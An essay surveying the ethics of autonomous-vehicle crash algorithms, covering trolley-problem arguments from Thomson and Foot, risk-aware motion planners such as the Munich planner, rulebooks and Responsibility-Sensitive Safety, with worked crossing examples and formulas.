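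An obvious reply is that some bystanders would sacrifice themselves if they could. Thomson thought that being ready to die for five strangers, merely on learning that one death would save them, was a serious moral defect. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Academic Philosophy* (2012) adds that being willing to die for five people wouldn't entitle anyone to kill somebody else for them. That seems right, but it makes the bystander's own unwillingness look irrelevant. The workman's lack of consent is then what matters, and Thomson could have said so without the third option. Shaver makes this objection to one reading of her argument in *Character and the Trolley*. He also points out that doing nothing results in five deaths, and that most people think this worse than killing the one, though they know he hasn't consented.

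Her second premise has some force against people who choose how their own car behaves. In the crossing example, an owner who rules out hitting the barrier because she doesn't want to take the risk herself has little standing to demand that the car swerve at the cyclist instead. The premise has less force against a legislature writing one rule for everyone, because its members may end up in any of the positions.

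### Is the car a driver or a bystander?

These verdicts about the trolley cases depend partly on who is acting, so an engineer has to know which person in those cases the controller resembles before applying any of the verdicts to it.

A car that stays in its lane may be killing people, not only letting them die. Thomson noticed that a tram driver who fails to turn is just sitting there doing nothing, and yet he drives the tram into the five and kills them. A car's controller is more active than that driver. The car in the crossing example is rounding a bend, and the controller has to steer continuously to keep it in its lane. If the controller stopped steering, the car would run off the bend, whereas a tram follows its rails even if the driver does nothing.

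Programming a car never to swerve doesn't mean that it merely lets people die when it hits them. Foot warns against treating every omission as allowing something to happen. An actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it, and it would be odd to say he only allowed it to be spoiled. The kind of allowing she contrasts with killing requires a sequence of events already under way, which the agent could interrupt but doesn't. The company that put the car on the road and wrote its rule helped start the sequence that leads to the crash, so the company does more than fail to interrupt it.

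For an ordinary car, the driver therefore seems the better comparison. On Foot's account, the controller should cause the least injury it can. Thomson's later argument doesn't conflict with this, because it is about someone who does a good deed by harming another person. A driver who turns away from five people is trying not to kill them, which is already his duty.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, writes that if philosophers can't explain why redirecting is acceptable, one option is to stop treating it as a viable manoeuvre. He cites Thomson's change of mind as an example. He wants braking to be the default in a crash. There may be good reasons for this, such as the difficulty of predicting where a swerving car will end up, but Thomson's 2008 argument supports it only if the car counts as a bystander.

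The comparison with the driver also has limits. Thomson describes a surgeon who has carelessly given five patients a drug that destroys their organs. If they die, he will have killed them, so his choice, like the driver's, is in a sense between killing five and killing one. He is still not permitted to cut up a healthy visitor to save them. Thomson argues that what someone may do depends on the options they have at the time. The driver can still choose whom to hit, but the surgeon has already given the drug that will kill the five.

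A car that can still steer as it approaches a crossing is in the same position as the trolley driver. A manufacturer that discovers it has sold thousands of cars with faulty brakes is closer to the surgeon's position. It has a strong duty to prevent the deaths it would otherwise cause, but this doesn't permit it to use any means, such as sending other people's cars to block the faulty ones.

Welzel's railway official, who diverted the runaway freight car, falls between the driver and the bystander. He didn't set the car moving, so if he had left the points alone he would have let the passengers die. But his job, like a driver's, included protecting people on the line. Thomson understood why somebody might feel that this duty separates a driver from a passer-by, though she didn't think it decided what either was permitted to do. On Foot's account, such a duty doesn't turn a failure to help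 into a killing, so the official should have left the points alone. Welzel's verdict is compatible with this conclusion because it was only about blame. Software that operates railway points or a floodgate usually resembles the official more than the driver, because the danger it responds to often started somewhere else.

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recounts Frances Kamm's 1996 example of a self-driving ambulance. Its programmers must decide whether it should always get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it crashes into pedestrians on the way, or never do so. Kamm later discussed real self-driving cars in *The Use and Abuse of the Trolley Problem* (2020). According to Nyholm, she thinks their ethics differ in important ways from what interested her in the ambulance.

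On Foot's account, at least, the two cases differ in what endangers the people who could be saved. The ambulance's patients are dying of something the ambulance didn't cause, so running over a pedestrian to save them would mean injuring one person to aid others. At the crossing, the car itself endangers the pedestrians. An engineer can therefore accept that the ambulance should never run anyone over and still consistently program an ordinary car to steer towards the smaller group.

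### What the programmer intends

An engineer who writes "minimise expected deaths" knows that the rule will sometimes send a car towards a cyclist. Something like Thomson's vanishing test can check whether she intends this, and in software she can run the test literally by deleting the cyclist from the simulation. In the version of the crossing example where a parked lorry blocks the right-hand side, the car swerves left. With the cyclist deleted, the expected deaths from swerving left fall from 0.52 to 0.02, so the rule favours that manoeuvre even more strongly. The manoeuvre therefore doesn't depend on hitting anyone.

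This doesn't by itself excuse the engineer. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They didn't want their customers to die and gained nothing from the deaths, but they were still murderers. Double effect permits only side effects that the agent's aim justifies. Sparing two pedestrians might justify endangering a cyclist, but a company that programmed its cars to endanger a cyclist rather than scratch their paint couldn't defend itself by saying it had no wish to hurt cyclists.

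Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025) adapts the footbridge case to the road. As Hölzer describes it, an empty self-driving car's brakes fail as it approaches a red light, and it is about to hit five pedestrians. The only way to save them is to steer a small automated car carrying one passenger into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair think this is impermissible, just like pushing the man off the bridge, although they accept redirecting a car to avoid a greater harm.

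Their verdict is attractive, but double effect supports it less easily than it supports the verdict on the footbridge. The man on the bridge stops the trolley with his body, whereas the small car blocks the road with almost no contribution from its passenger. The five pedestrians would survive even if the passenger vanished just before the collision, so his death is a side effect, like that of the sixth patient in Foot's hospital. A defender of the doctrine could say that driving a man into a collision is too close to harming him for his death to count as a mere side effect, but would then need the measure of closeness that Foot found missing.

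Foot's duties explain the verdict if the choice belongs to a rescuer who had nothing to do with the runaway, because the rescuer would be injuring one person to help five. But if one company operates both cars, it could claim that it will kill either five people with one car or one person with the other, and should choose the lesser injury. Thomson's account gives a better reason for refusing. The runaway would threaten the passenger only because somebody had moved him into its path, and taking a person somewhere dangerous without his consent wrongs him even if the cars miss each other.

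Hölzer doubts that vehicles could coordinate such a rescue soon, and thinks that Paulo and Kirchmair expect too much from cars sharing information. But the case shows that if one controller ran a whole fleet and aimed only to minimise deaths, it would treat every occupied car as a possible obstacle to place in front of a runaway. Preventing this would take a separate rule about how the controller may use the vehicles, because expected deaths alone don't distinguish using an occupied car as an obstacle from an ordinary swerve.

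### People inside and outside the danger

Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, argue that minimising harm doesn't distinguish people who are involved in an impending crash from people who aren't. They criticise the argument that, before any accident happens, harm minimisation is in everyone's self-interest. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had used a version of this argument in 2017 to defend harm minimisation for cars.

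The objection is based on the "survival lottery" that the philosopher John Harris described in 1975. Whenever two or more patients need organs and none are available, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person and transplant the organs. Fewer people die this way, so everybody has a better chance of a long life. A self-interested person choosing in advance should apparently vote for the lottery. Most people find it monstrous, which suggests that a rule can improve everybody's prospects and still wrong the people killed under it.

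This is a serious problem for the argument from prior self-interest, but it doesn't yet show that cars are like the lottery. The patients are dying of organ failure, and a doctor who refuses to kill anyone does not injure them, whereas pedestrians who die in a collision are killed by the car. A defender of harm minimisation can therefore reject the lottery because it kills people to help others, and still let a car choose the smaller of two injuries.

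Hübner and White suggest two ways to make their distinction precise. One follows Foot in saying that people already in danger have a positive right to assistance, while people outside it have a negative right to be left alone. This fits a rescuer who comes across an accident, but not a car that is about to run somebody over, since a pedestrian in its path also has a negative right not to be injured by it. Foot herself lists being "uninvolved in the threatened disaster" as a consideration that might matter in addition to the two kinds of duty.

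On the other version, which draws on Thomson, uninvolved people have stronger claims against interference. This version works better for cars because it doesn't require the controller to be a rescuer. Someone on a pavement has a claim like that of the patient at the mayor's picnic table. But people on a pedestrian crossing have also relied on an assurance that cars will stop for them. It isn't obvious that the cyclist's claim is stronger than theirs merely because the car was already heading for the crossing.

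Hübner and White would keep harm minimisation but add constraints that protect the uninvolved. In the crossing example, the pedestrians are involved, and presumably so is the occupant of the car about to crash, but the cyclist isn't. If an absolute constraint rules out swerving at him, the controller takes the better remaining option and hits the barrier, as it would have done anyway. If the lorry blocks the right-hand side, the constraint makes the car brake instead of swerving at the cyclist. This raises expected deaths from 0.52 to 0.61, or about nine more deaths per hundred such cases.

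Many people would accept the extra expected deaths from braking to avoid turning a car on someone who was safe. But the difference grows quickly with the number of pedestrians. With ten people on the crossing, each facing a 30% risk, braking gives 3.01 expected deaths and swerving left still gives 0.52. An absolute constraint would still have the car brake. A constraint that allows exceptions when enough people are at risk seems more reasonable, and would be closer to Foot's own view, but somebody would have to set the threshold.

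Timing is also a practical difficulty because the controller keeps revising its choice. Once a car has begun to swerve left, the cyclist is in danger and the pedestrians may not be. If the controller reassessed who was involved at each revision, it would start treating the pedestrians as uninvolved and protecting them from the threat now facing the cyclist. It would have to fix the list of people involved at some earlier moment, such as when it first detected that a collision was unavoidable, and the car's position at that moment may depend partly on chance details of how it had been driving.

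### What agreement about the cases shows

In 2007, Marc Hauser and colleagues surveyed people's judgments about the switch and footbridge cases. About 90% of respondents thought it permissible to throw the switch, but only about 10% thought it permissible to push the man, according to figures cited by Paulo and Kirchmair and reported by Hölzer.

Such a large difference is good evidence that the contrast isn't peculiar to philosophers. It is also evidence against any claim that people care only about the number of deaths, which is the same in both cases. Anyone who wants cars to minimise deaths by every available means would have to explain why most people are mistaken about the footbridge.

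But the survey can't show that the majority is right. Thomson shared the common view of the switch case for decades, then gave it up because of an argument, and counting the people who still hold that view doesn't answer her argument. Shaver's appeal to what most people think gives some reason to doubt her premises, though it would be stronger if those people had considered the three-option case first.

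The survey question was also about a person at a switch, although a car seems more comparable to the driver, and it was about what is permissible, not what is required. Thomson reports that everyone she asked about the tram driver agreed that he could turn, but they disagreed about whether he had to. Someone who thinks a bystander may throw the switch can also think he may leave it alone. An engineer can't leave both options open, because the car will do one or the other. 90% agreement that swerving is allowed is consistent with programming the car to stay in its lane.

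## Probabilities instead of certain deaths

Someone judging the switch or footbridge case knows who will die, whereas a car's controller works with probabilities, and its choices affect people's safety long before a crash is near. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a car driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left raises the danger to the people in the car, who could be badly hurt in a collision with such a heavy vehicle, while moving right raises the danger to the cyclist. Wherever the controller puts the car in the lane, it divides the danger between the car's occupants and the cyclist on every such trip, even if nobody ever gets hurt.

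Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, argued in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that the trolley problem, with its certain outcomes, is too narrow a guide to automated driving. He proposed risk management instead, which changes the question from who dies to who bears how much risk. Geisslinger and colleagues see it as an advantage that this approach covers ordinary driving as well as dilemmas. Engineers who adopt it don't need a separate program for emergencies, since the same objective can govern both how much room a car gives a cyclist and what it does in a dilemma at a crossing.

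Small risks still add up to deaths across a fleet. Suppose that keeping slightly closer to a cyclist raises the cyclist's chance of dying by one in ten million each time a car passes. A fleet that passes cyclists 100 million times a year would then kill about ten more of them annually. Nobody would have chosen those ten people, and each would have had less to complain about beforehand than someone a car deliberately steers at. But the engineers could predict roughly how many people would die, and that all of them would be cyclists. Risk management gives the engineers quantities to compare, such as cyclist deaths and car occupant deaths, but it doesn't determine how to trade one against the other or how much danger traffic may create in total.

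### Why a car has to accept some risk

A car could not move under a rule against imposing any risk, even though such a rule would settle these questions. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, after a 2010 paper by Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause about robots in dense crowds. The further ahead a robot predicts where each person will be, the less certain its predictions become, until every path might lead into somebody and the robot stops.

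Cars have the same difficulty. Many planners, the parts of a controller that list and score manoeuvres, describe a cyclist's future position with a bell-shaped distribution. The probability gets very low far from the centre but never reaches zero, so every route past the cyclist carries some risk of a collision. Standing still in the road is also risky, because another driver may hit the car from behind.

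Traffic law already allows some danger in return for mobility. As Geisslinger and colleagues point out, speed limits and safe-distance rules implicitly balance risk against traffic flow. An automated car needs an explicit figure, which people can argue about more easily than one implied by a speed limit.

### How the Munich planner estimates danger

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published in 2022 was an early attempt to build the distribution of risk into working software. They developed it at the Technical University of Munich and made the code public. The planner repeatedly generates possible paths and estimates their risks, sorts the paths by validity, assigns a penalty to each path in the best group, and executes the start of the path with the lowest penalty.

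The planner begins with a rough route to the destination and generates many possible continuations, each lasting two seconds. They differ in how far left or right of the route the car ends up and how fast it is going by then. Geisslinger found in his preliminary experiments that looking further ahead took more computing time and brought no significant improvement. But a car at 130 km/h covers about 72 metres in two seconds, and would usually need more than that to stop.

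Next, the planner predicts where other road users will be. It uses Wale-Net, a neural network that takes in up to two seconds of a road user's past movement, the movements of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For every tenth of a second ahead, the network gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The planner lays the car's outline over this spread and adds up the probability inside. If 4% of the spread for a cyclist lies under the outline at some moment, the collision probability for that moment is 4%. This figure leaves out errors in detecting the cyclist or steering the car, because the planner models only uncertainty about what others will do.

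It then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each party. The main input is the sudden change in a road user's speed. For a collision between A and B, the formula is:

change in A's speed = mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here v_A and v_B are the two speeds and α is the angle between the directions of travel. The square root is the relative speed, which equals the difference between the two speeds when both travel in the same direction and their sum when they meet head-on. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the collision changes the pedestrian's speed by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5.

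A second formula converts the change in speed into a figure between 0 and 1:

harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × change in speed − c_area))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises with the change in speed. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people with a vehicle body around them and people without one. The constant c_area depends on where the impact lands. In the raw records, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the other side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. They removed this bias by treating both sides alike.

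The resulting figure is the probability that a collision causes an injury of at least level 3 on a standard six-level scale. This category includes both a badly broken thigh and injuries that nobody survives. Multiplying the figure by the collision probability gives the person's chance of a serious injury, not the expected number of deaths. Geisslinger and colleagues didn't want to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but their measure treats the two as equally bad. If two manoeuvres were equally likely to injure a pedestrian seriously, but one was far more likely to kill, the planner would assign the pedestrian the same risk for both.

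The planner calculates this for every moment of a path and uses the highest result as the person's risk for the whole path. Adding the results together would count one possible collision several times. However, the highest result can understate the danger if the car stays close to someone for a while.

### The ceiling and the weighted sum

The planner next sorts the paths into four levels. The lowest level contains paths the car physically can't drive, the second contains paths that lead into a predicted collision, and the third contains paths whose risk exceeds a ceiling called the maximum acceptable risk. Paths that pass all these checks are valid and form the top level. The planner chooses only from the highest level that contains any path, so a car behind a cyclist stays there if overtaking would exceed the ceiling.

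At the crossing, a ceiling of 5% would rule out all three manoeuvres. The planner would then ignore comfort and progress and choose by risk alone, so the ceiling wouldn't determine who bears the danger. A little earlier, it could rule out the car's speed around the bend, if the planner looks far enough ahead to detect the danger.

*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making* (2023), a follow-up, tested the ceiling in 2,000 simulated scenarios and found that lower ceilings can reduce the resulting risks. It is still hard to say how high the ceiling should be. Geisslinger and colleagues left the number open but suggested the present level of safety with human drivers as a first indication. They expect people to accept automated cars widely only if the cars are considerably safer than that.

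To compare the remaining paths, the planner adds up weighted penalties for the average risk across everyone detected, the mean gap in risk between them, and the greatest possible harm. On valid paths it also adds penalties for comfort and progress. Harm here means the probability that a collision seriously injures someone, so the greatest-harm penalty reflects that probability but ignores how likely the collision is.

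Geisslinger and colleagues use average risk instead of total risk so that the cost stays in the same range however many people are present. But with fixed weights, averaging also makes the total danger count for less, relative to the harm to the worst-off person, on a busy street than on a quiet one. At the crossing, the average risk is 0.0525 lower if the car hits the barrier than if it brakes. If sixteen more people stood nearby, all of them safe, this difference would shrink to 0.0105, while the greatest harm would stay the same.

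A fourth term reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person is responsible for the danger. The December 2022 preprint misprints it. The equation there subtracts the average-risk term from itself, which would remove total risk from the objective altogether. The July 2022 preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues correctly subtracts the responsibility term, but still has a problem of scale. Risk is an average in that equation while the responsibility discount is a plain sum. With four people present, anyone whose responsibility value was above 0.25 would count negatively, so these two terms together would reward the car for endangering them. The version in Geisslinger's thesis avoids this by dividing the discount by the number of people:

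risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × mean gap + w_M × greatest harm − (w_B ÷ number of people) × responsibility discount

The 2022 work gave no final values for the weights w_B, w_E and w_M. To find them, Geisslinger ran an online survey of nine questions. Each question described two people and two options, and gave each person's probability of a collision and the harm it would cause. Participants judged the options as outside observers. He excluded anyone who answered a question in under two seconds, which left 247 people. Their answers gave average weights of 53.5% for average risk, 34.7% for greatest harm and 11.7% for the mean gap.

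A weighted sum of the three costs could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. This is good evidence that the formula describes how these people judge simple cases, but much weaker evidence for any particular weights, because most participants were men in their twenties, Germans were heavily over-represented, and people's weights varied widely.

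The table applies both sets of weights to the crossing, leaving responsibility out. The greatest harm is again the same for all three manoeuvres.

| | Brake in lane | Swerve left | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.153 | 0.130 | 0.100 |
| Mean gap | 0.198 | 0.253 | 0.200 |
| Greatest harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk cost with equal weights | 0.450 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| Risk cost with survey weights | 0.452 | 0.446 | 0.424 |

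The car hits the barrier under either set of weights. But if a parked lorry blocks the right-hand side, the car brakes under equal weights and swerves towards the cyclist under the survey weights. It brakes if the weight on the mean gap is more than about 41% of the weight on average risk, and swerves if it is less. It would be hard to defend letting that choice depend on who happened to answer an online survey.

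### What happened in the simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner, using equal weights, in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic problems. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which took no account of risk. Some scenarios came from recordings of real city, country and motorway traffic. Others were designed to be dangerous, so the risks were higher than on ordinary roads. According to Geisslinger, the winning planners in a 2023 CommonRoad competition solved only 36% of the problems in one phase and 50% in the other.

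Most of the estimated risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The risk to the automated car was similar with the ethical and the selfish planner, but the ethical planner produced much lower risks for other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Compared with the selfish planner, it moved some risk from these vulnerable road users to the car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose. They still faced higher risks than the car because a collision hurts them more.

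This result is encouraging, but the planner chose its paths using the same risk estimates that the researchers then compared. The injuries in simulated accidents are a more independent check, and they only partly supported the finding. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Either could be the reason, but the reduction in actual harm remains less certain than the reduction in estimated risk.

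The other vehicles followed fixed courses and didn't react to the automated car. This made the planners easy to compare, since each met the same traffic, but it also produced unrealistic situations, such as a driver slowly running into the back of the car without braking. Because the simulated drivers could never take responsibility for avoiding a collision, the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test. The results therefore don't show how that term would affect anyone's safety.

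In his thesis, Geisslinger also tested each of the three principles alone. Minimising average risk led to the lowest total harm. Equalising risk caused more harm to the automated car but less to vulnerable road users, and a similar amount to other road users overall. Equality is therefore a poor objective by itself, but it did help the people it was meant to help in these simulations. The planner that considered only the greatest possible harm produced the highest peak risks for every group. This is to be expected from a rule that ignores how likely a collision is, and it gives little reason to reject a worst-off rule that compares people's actual risks.

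When the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, TUM (2023) reported that the software had run only in simulation. The university planned to test it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

### Risk from the other driver's position

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) soon replied to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they objected that the planner took some ethical principles out of context and that the principles could directly oppose each other. The principles do conflict at the blocked crossing, where average risk favours swerving and the mean gap favours braking. This isn't necessarily a fault, because weights exist to settle such conflicts. But defending each principle separately isn't enough to defend what the car does.

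Tolksdorf and colleagues also complain that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the automated car's position. They argue that two parties to a possible collision can face different risks, because one would suffer worse injuries or knows less about what the other will do. For example, a driver can't easily predict the movements of a car in her blind spot, even if that car's sensors track her perfectly. They are right that the planner ignores what other people know, but they overstate the point about injuries, because the planner's harm formula already gives different values to a pedestrian and the car that hits her.

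Their own planner estimates how uncertain nearby road users are about the car's next movements, and uses this to calculate the risk from their point of view. Its egoistic setting minimises the risk from the car's point of view, its altruistic setting minimises the risk from everyone else's, and its collective setting minimises the average of the two. They ran it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings made on a US highway.

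The collective setting reduced the estimated risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic setting, and raised the risk to the car itself by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic setting, which ignored the risk to the car's own occupants, did worst overall because it put the car in considerably more danger without consistently protecting others better than the collective setting did.

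The car's behaviour also depended on how predictable it was to other drivers. In one merging scenario, it sped up and took a narrow gap when they were fairly sure what it would do, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind them when they were less sure. Many human drivers are similarly cautious when they doubt that somebody has seen them.

The reported improvements are in estimated risk, not in injuries. Models of what other drivers expect are still at an early stage, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. Their simulated drivers also didn't react to the car. On a real road, a surprised driver could brake or swerve suddenly and cause a crash, which the simulation couldn't show.

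It also isn't clear that the other driver's estimate should count as a separate risk. A collision between two vehicles happens to both of them or to neither, so if the two sides give it different probabilities, at least one of them is missing information. The controller should use its best estimate of the probability that they will collide, including the chance that it startles somebody into a mistake. How dangerous the manoeuvre looks to the other driver might also matter, because frightening people is itself a harm. But if a planner counts fear as a chance of injury, the two become hard to weigh against each other.

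### When the estimates are wrong

While testing their planner, Tolksdorf and colleagues noticed that Wale-Net often made physically impossible predictions and was overconfident, especially about the first moments ahead. When a prediction exceeded a limit on acceleration, they replaced it with a simpler one that assumed constant speed and turning rate. The Munich planner used the same network, so its risk figures may have the same fault. An overconfident predictor makes the spread around a cyclist's expected position too narrow. A path that just misses this position then looks safer than it is, and the car may pass too close.

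The crossing example has so far assumed that the controller's estimates are correct. Suppose instead that the cyclist's true probability of death is lower than the estimated 0.50. A car minimising expected deaths compares 0.52 for swerving left, towards the cyclist, with 0.40 for the barrier, and hits the barrier. If the cyclist's true probability were 0.38, the two manoeuvres would have the same expected deaths. If it were lower still, meaning the controller had overestimated it by more than 0.12, swerving left would have been better.

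If the true probability is 0.30, this mistake adds only 0.08 expected deaths, but it raises the occupant's risk of dying from 2% to 40% and lowers the cyclist's from 30% to zero.

An error of this size is easy to make because the 0.50 is the product of two uncertain figures, such as a 62.5% chance of a collision and an 80% chance that the collision kills. If both figures are 15% higher than they should be, the true risk is just under 0.38. An underestimate can also lead to the wrong choice. When the lorry blocks the right-hand side, the car swerves left on an estimate of 0.50, but it should brake if the cyclist's true risk is above 0.59.

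Uncertainty alone doesn't undermine the choice. Suppose swerving would kill the cyclist in half the cases where the controller estimates a 0.50 chance of death. Hitting the barrier would then still be the policy with the fewest expected deaths, even though some of those cyclists were in less danger than estimated. A consistent bias across the fleet is more serious. If the estimates are generally too high for cyclists, the occupants bear risks they shouldn't, and if they are too low, the cyclists do.

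A cautious engineer might raise the estimates for cyclists to allow for errors. This could be justified, but it moves risk onto occupants, so the engineer should defend it as a choice about who bears the danger. She can check the original estimates against near misses and ordinary collisions. Accuracy in those cases would be reassuring, though the estimates might be less accurate in a rare emergency.

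## Hard limits and ranked rules

An engineer who distrusts a controller's estimates may want to forbid some manoeuvres outright instead of giving them a high penalty, which a large enough benefit can still outweigh. Suppose a wall replaces the cyclist in the crossing example, so that the car can only brake or hit the barrier, and the engineers give the occupant's risk five times the weight of anyone else's. Hitting the barrier then has a weighted risk of 5 × 0.40 = 2.00, while braking has a weighted risk of 0.05 for the occupant plus 0.30 for each pedestrian. The car brakes if there are six or fewer pedestrians and hits the barrier if there are seven or more. If the engineers instead set a hard limit of 0.05 on the occupant's risk, the car brakes however many pedestrians there are.

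Hard limits can also shift harm onto people the limits don't concern. In the original example, the cap of 0.05 rules out the barrier, so a car minimising expected deaths now swerves at the cyclist. The engineers might add a second limit like Hübner and White's, which bans redirecting danger onto people who weren't already threatened. The table again counts the occupant as threatened.

| Hard limits | Manoeuvres left | What the car does | Expected deaths |
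|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Hits the barrier | 0.40 |
| Cap on the occupant's risk | Brake, swerve left | Swerves at the cyclist | 0.52 |
| Ban on redirecting danger | Brake, barrier | Hits the barrier | 0.40 |
| Both | Brake | Brakes in lane | 0.61 |

With both limits in force, the car takes the manoeuvre with the most expected deaths of the three. The ban adds no expected deaths on its own, but it adds 0.09 once the cap is in place. Engineers therefore have to test each limit together with all the others.

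### Collisions as limits, traffic law as a cost

Two Stanford engineers, Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, match these tools to two families of moral theory. Costs resemble consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and limits resemble deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when their results are good. Their starting point is an ordinary steering objective:

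J = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the desired path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

The controller picks the steering commands that make J smallest. A larger C₂ gives a gentler ride that strays further from the path.

Gerdes and Thornton advise against relying on a third term with an enormous weight to prevent collisions in this formula, because a cost many orders of magnitude larger than the others can make the calculation unstable and produce jerky or extreme commands. They make avoiding collisions a limit instead, so the controller chooses only among paths that miss everybody, however sharply it has to steer.

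They treat traffic law mostly as a cost, since human drivers do the same when they cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked van. In one of their simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. If the lane boundaries are hard limits, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there, which leaves following traffic a bigger obstacle to get around. If crossing a boundary only has a cost, the car can pass on the left when the oncoming lane is clear, or use the shoulder.

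In an unavoidable-harm case, no path may satisfy every limit. The controller then uses slack variables, which let it break a limit at a very high price. Gerdes and Thornton propose setting the prices to enforce three rules, in this order:

1. Don't collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. Don't collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break the first rule.
3. Don't collide with any other object, unless avoiding it would break either rule above.

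In the dilemmas this debate is about, the hard limits therefore become weights again, and how strictly the system follows the ranking depends on the penalties for breaking each limit.

At the crossing, the car would hit the barrier even if the impact were certain to kill the occupant, because the rules concern what the car hits, not how badly anyone is hurt. Gerdes and Thornton chose this deliberately, because a car can usually tell a cyclist from a wall but can't predict injuries well, and because they think society might accept some worse outcomes in return for clear rules. If a parked lorry blocks the right-hand option, both remaining manoeuvres break the first rule. Whether two pedestrians then count for more than one cyclist depends on how the engineers measure a violation.

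In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) addresses an earlier stage of the problem. Her controller sets the car's speed according to the estimated probability that a pedestrian will cross, and she tested it in a real vehicle on a closed course.

### Rulebooks

Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, wanted a ranking of rules that could be incomplete. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that gives an outcome a score of zero for full compliance and a higher score for a worse violation. The score for a speed-limit rule might be the time spent above the limit, so that a car with a good reason to speed does it only briefly. The score for a rule against hitting people might be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

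A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order, which ranks outcomes as follows:

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

If every rule ranks above or below every other, the rules work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. But a rulebook can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other, such as one that scores expected deaths outside the car and one that scores the occupant's risk.

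| | Brake in lane | Swerve left | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths outside the car | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Occupant's risk | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Suppose a car can hit a barrier, brake, or swerve at a cyclist. It hits the barrier if the rule about people outside the car ranks first, and brakes if the rule about its occupant does. If the two rules are unranked, none of the three outcomes counts as better than another, so the manufacturer's software may have the car do any of them, including swerve at the cyclist, which it would not do under either ranking.

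Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as useful because they let implementers decide details that the specification's writers don't care about. That is sensible in their own example, where a car passing an obstacle must choose between staying in its lane and leaving more room, but much less sensible for a choice between people. Censi and colleagues seem to agree, since they want public regulation, not engineers, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. They also prove that ranking two previously unranked rules never reverses a preference the rulebook already contained, so a country could add its own priorities to an international rulebook. Their production software had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

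One of their experiments shows that ranking collisions by fault can make a crash worse. They gave the planner false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second with limited braking. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before impact. When the planner gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed.

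*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) does something similar for control. Both describe a weighted sum as the special case where every rule has equal rank. That description is slightly incomplete, because equal rank doesn't determine how much of one violation makes up for another, so someone still has to choose the weights. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios, lets the ranking change with context. For an ambulance on duty, for instance, progress may rank above road rules, which allows it to drive against traffic.

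### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, tried to specify how a car must drive so that it never causes a crash in the first place. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or RSS, is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with one car following another and define the smallest safe gap:

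safe distance = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b_min or more. The front car brakes at b_max or less. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

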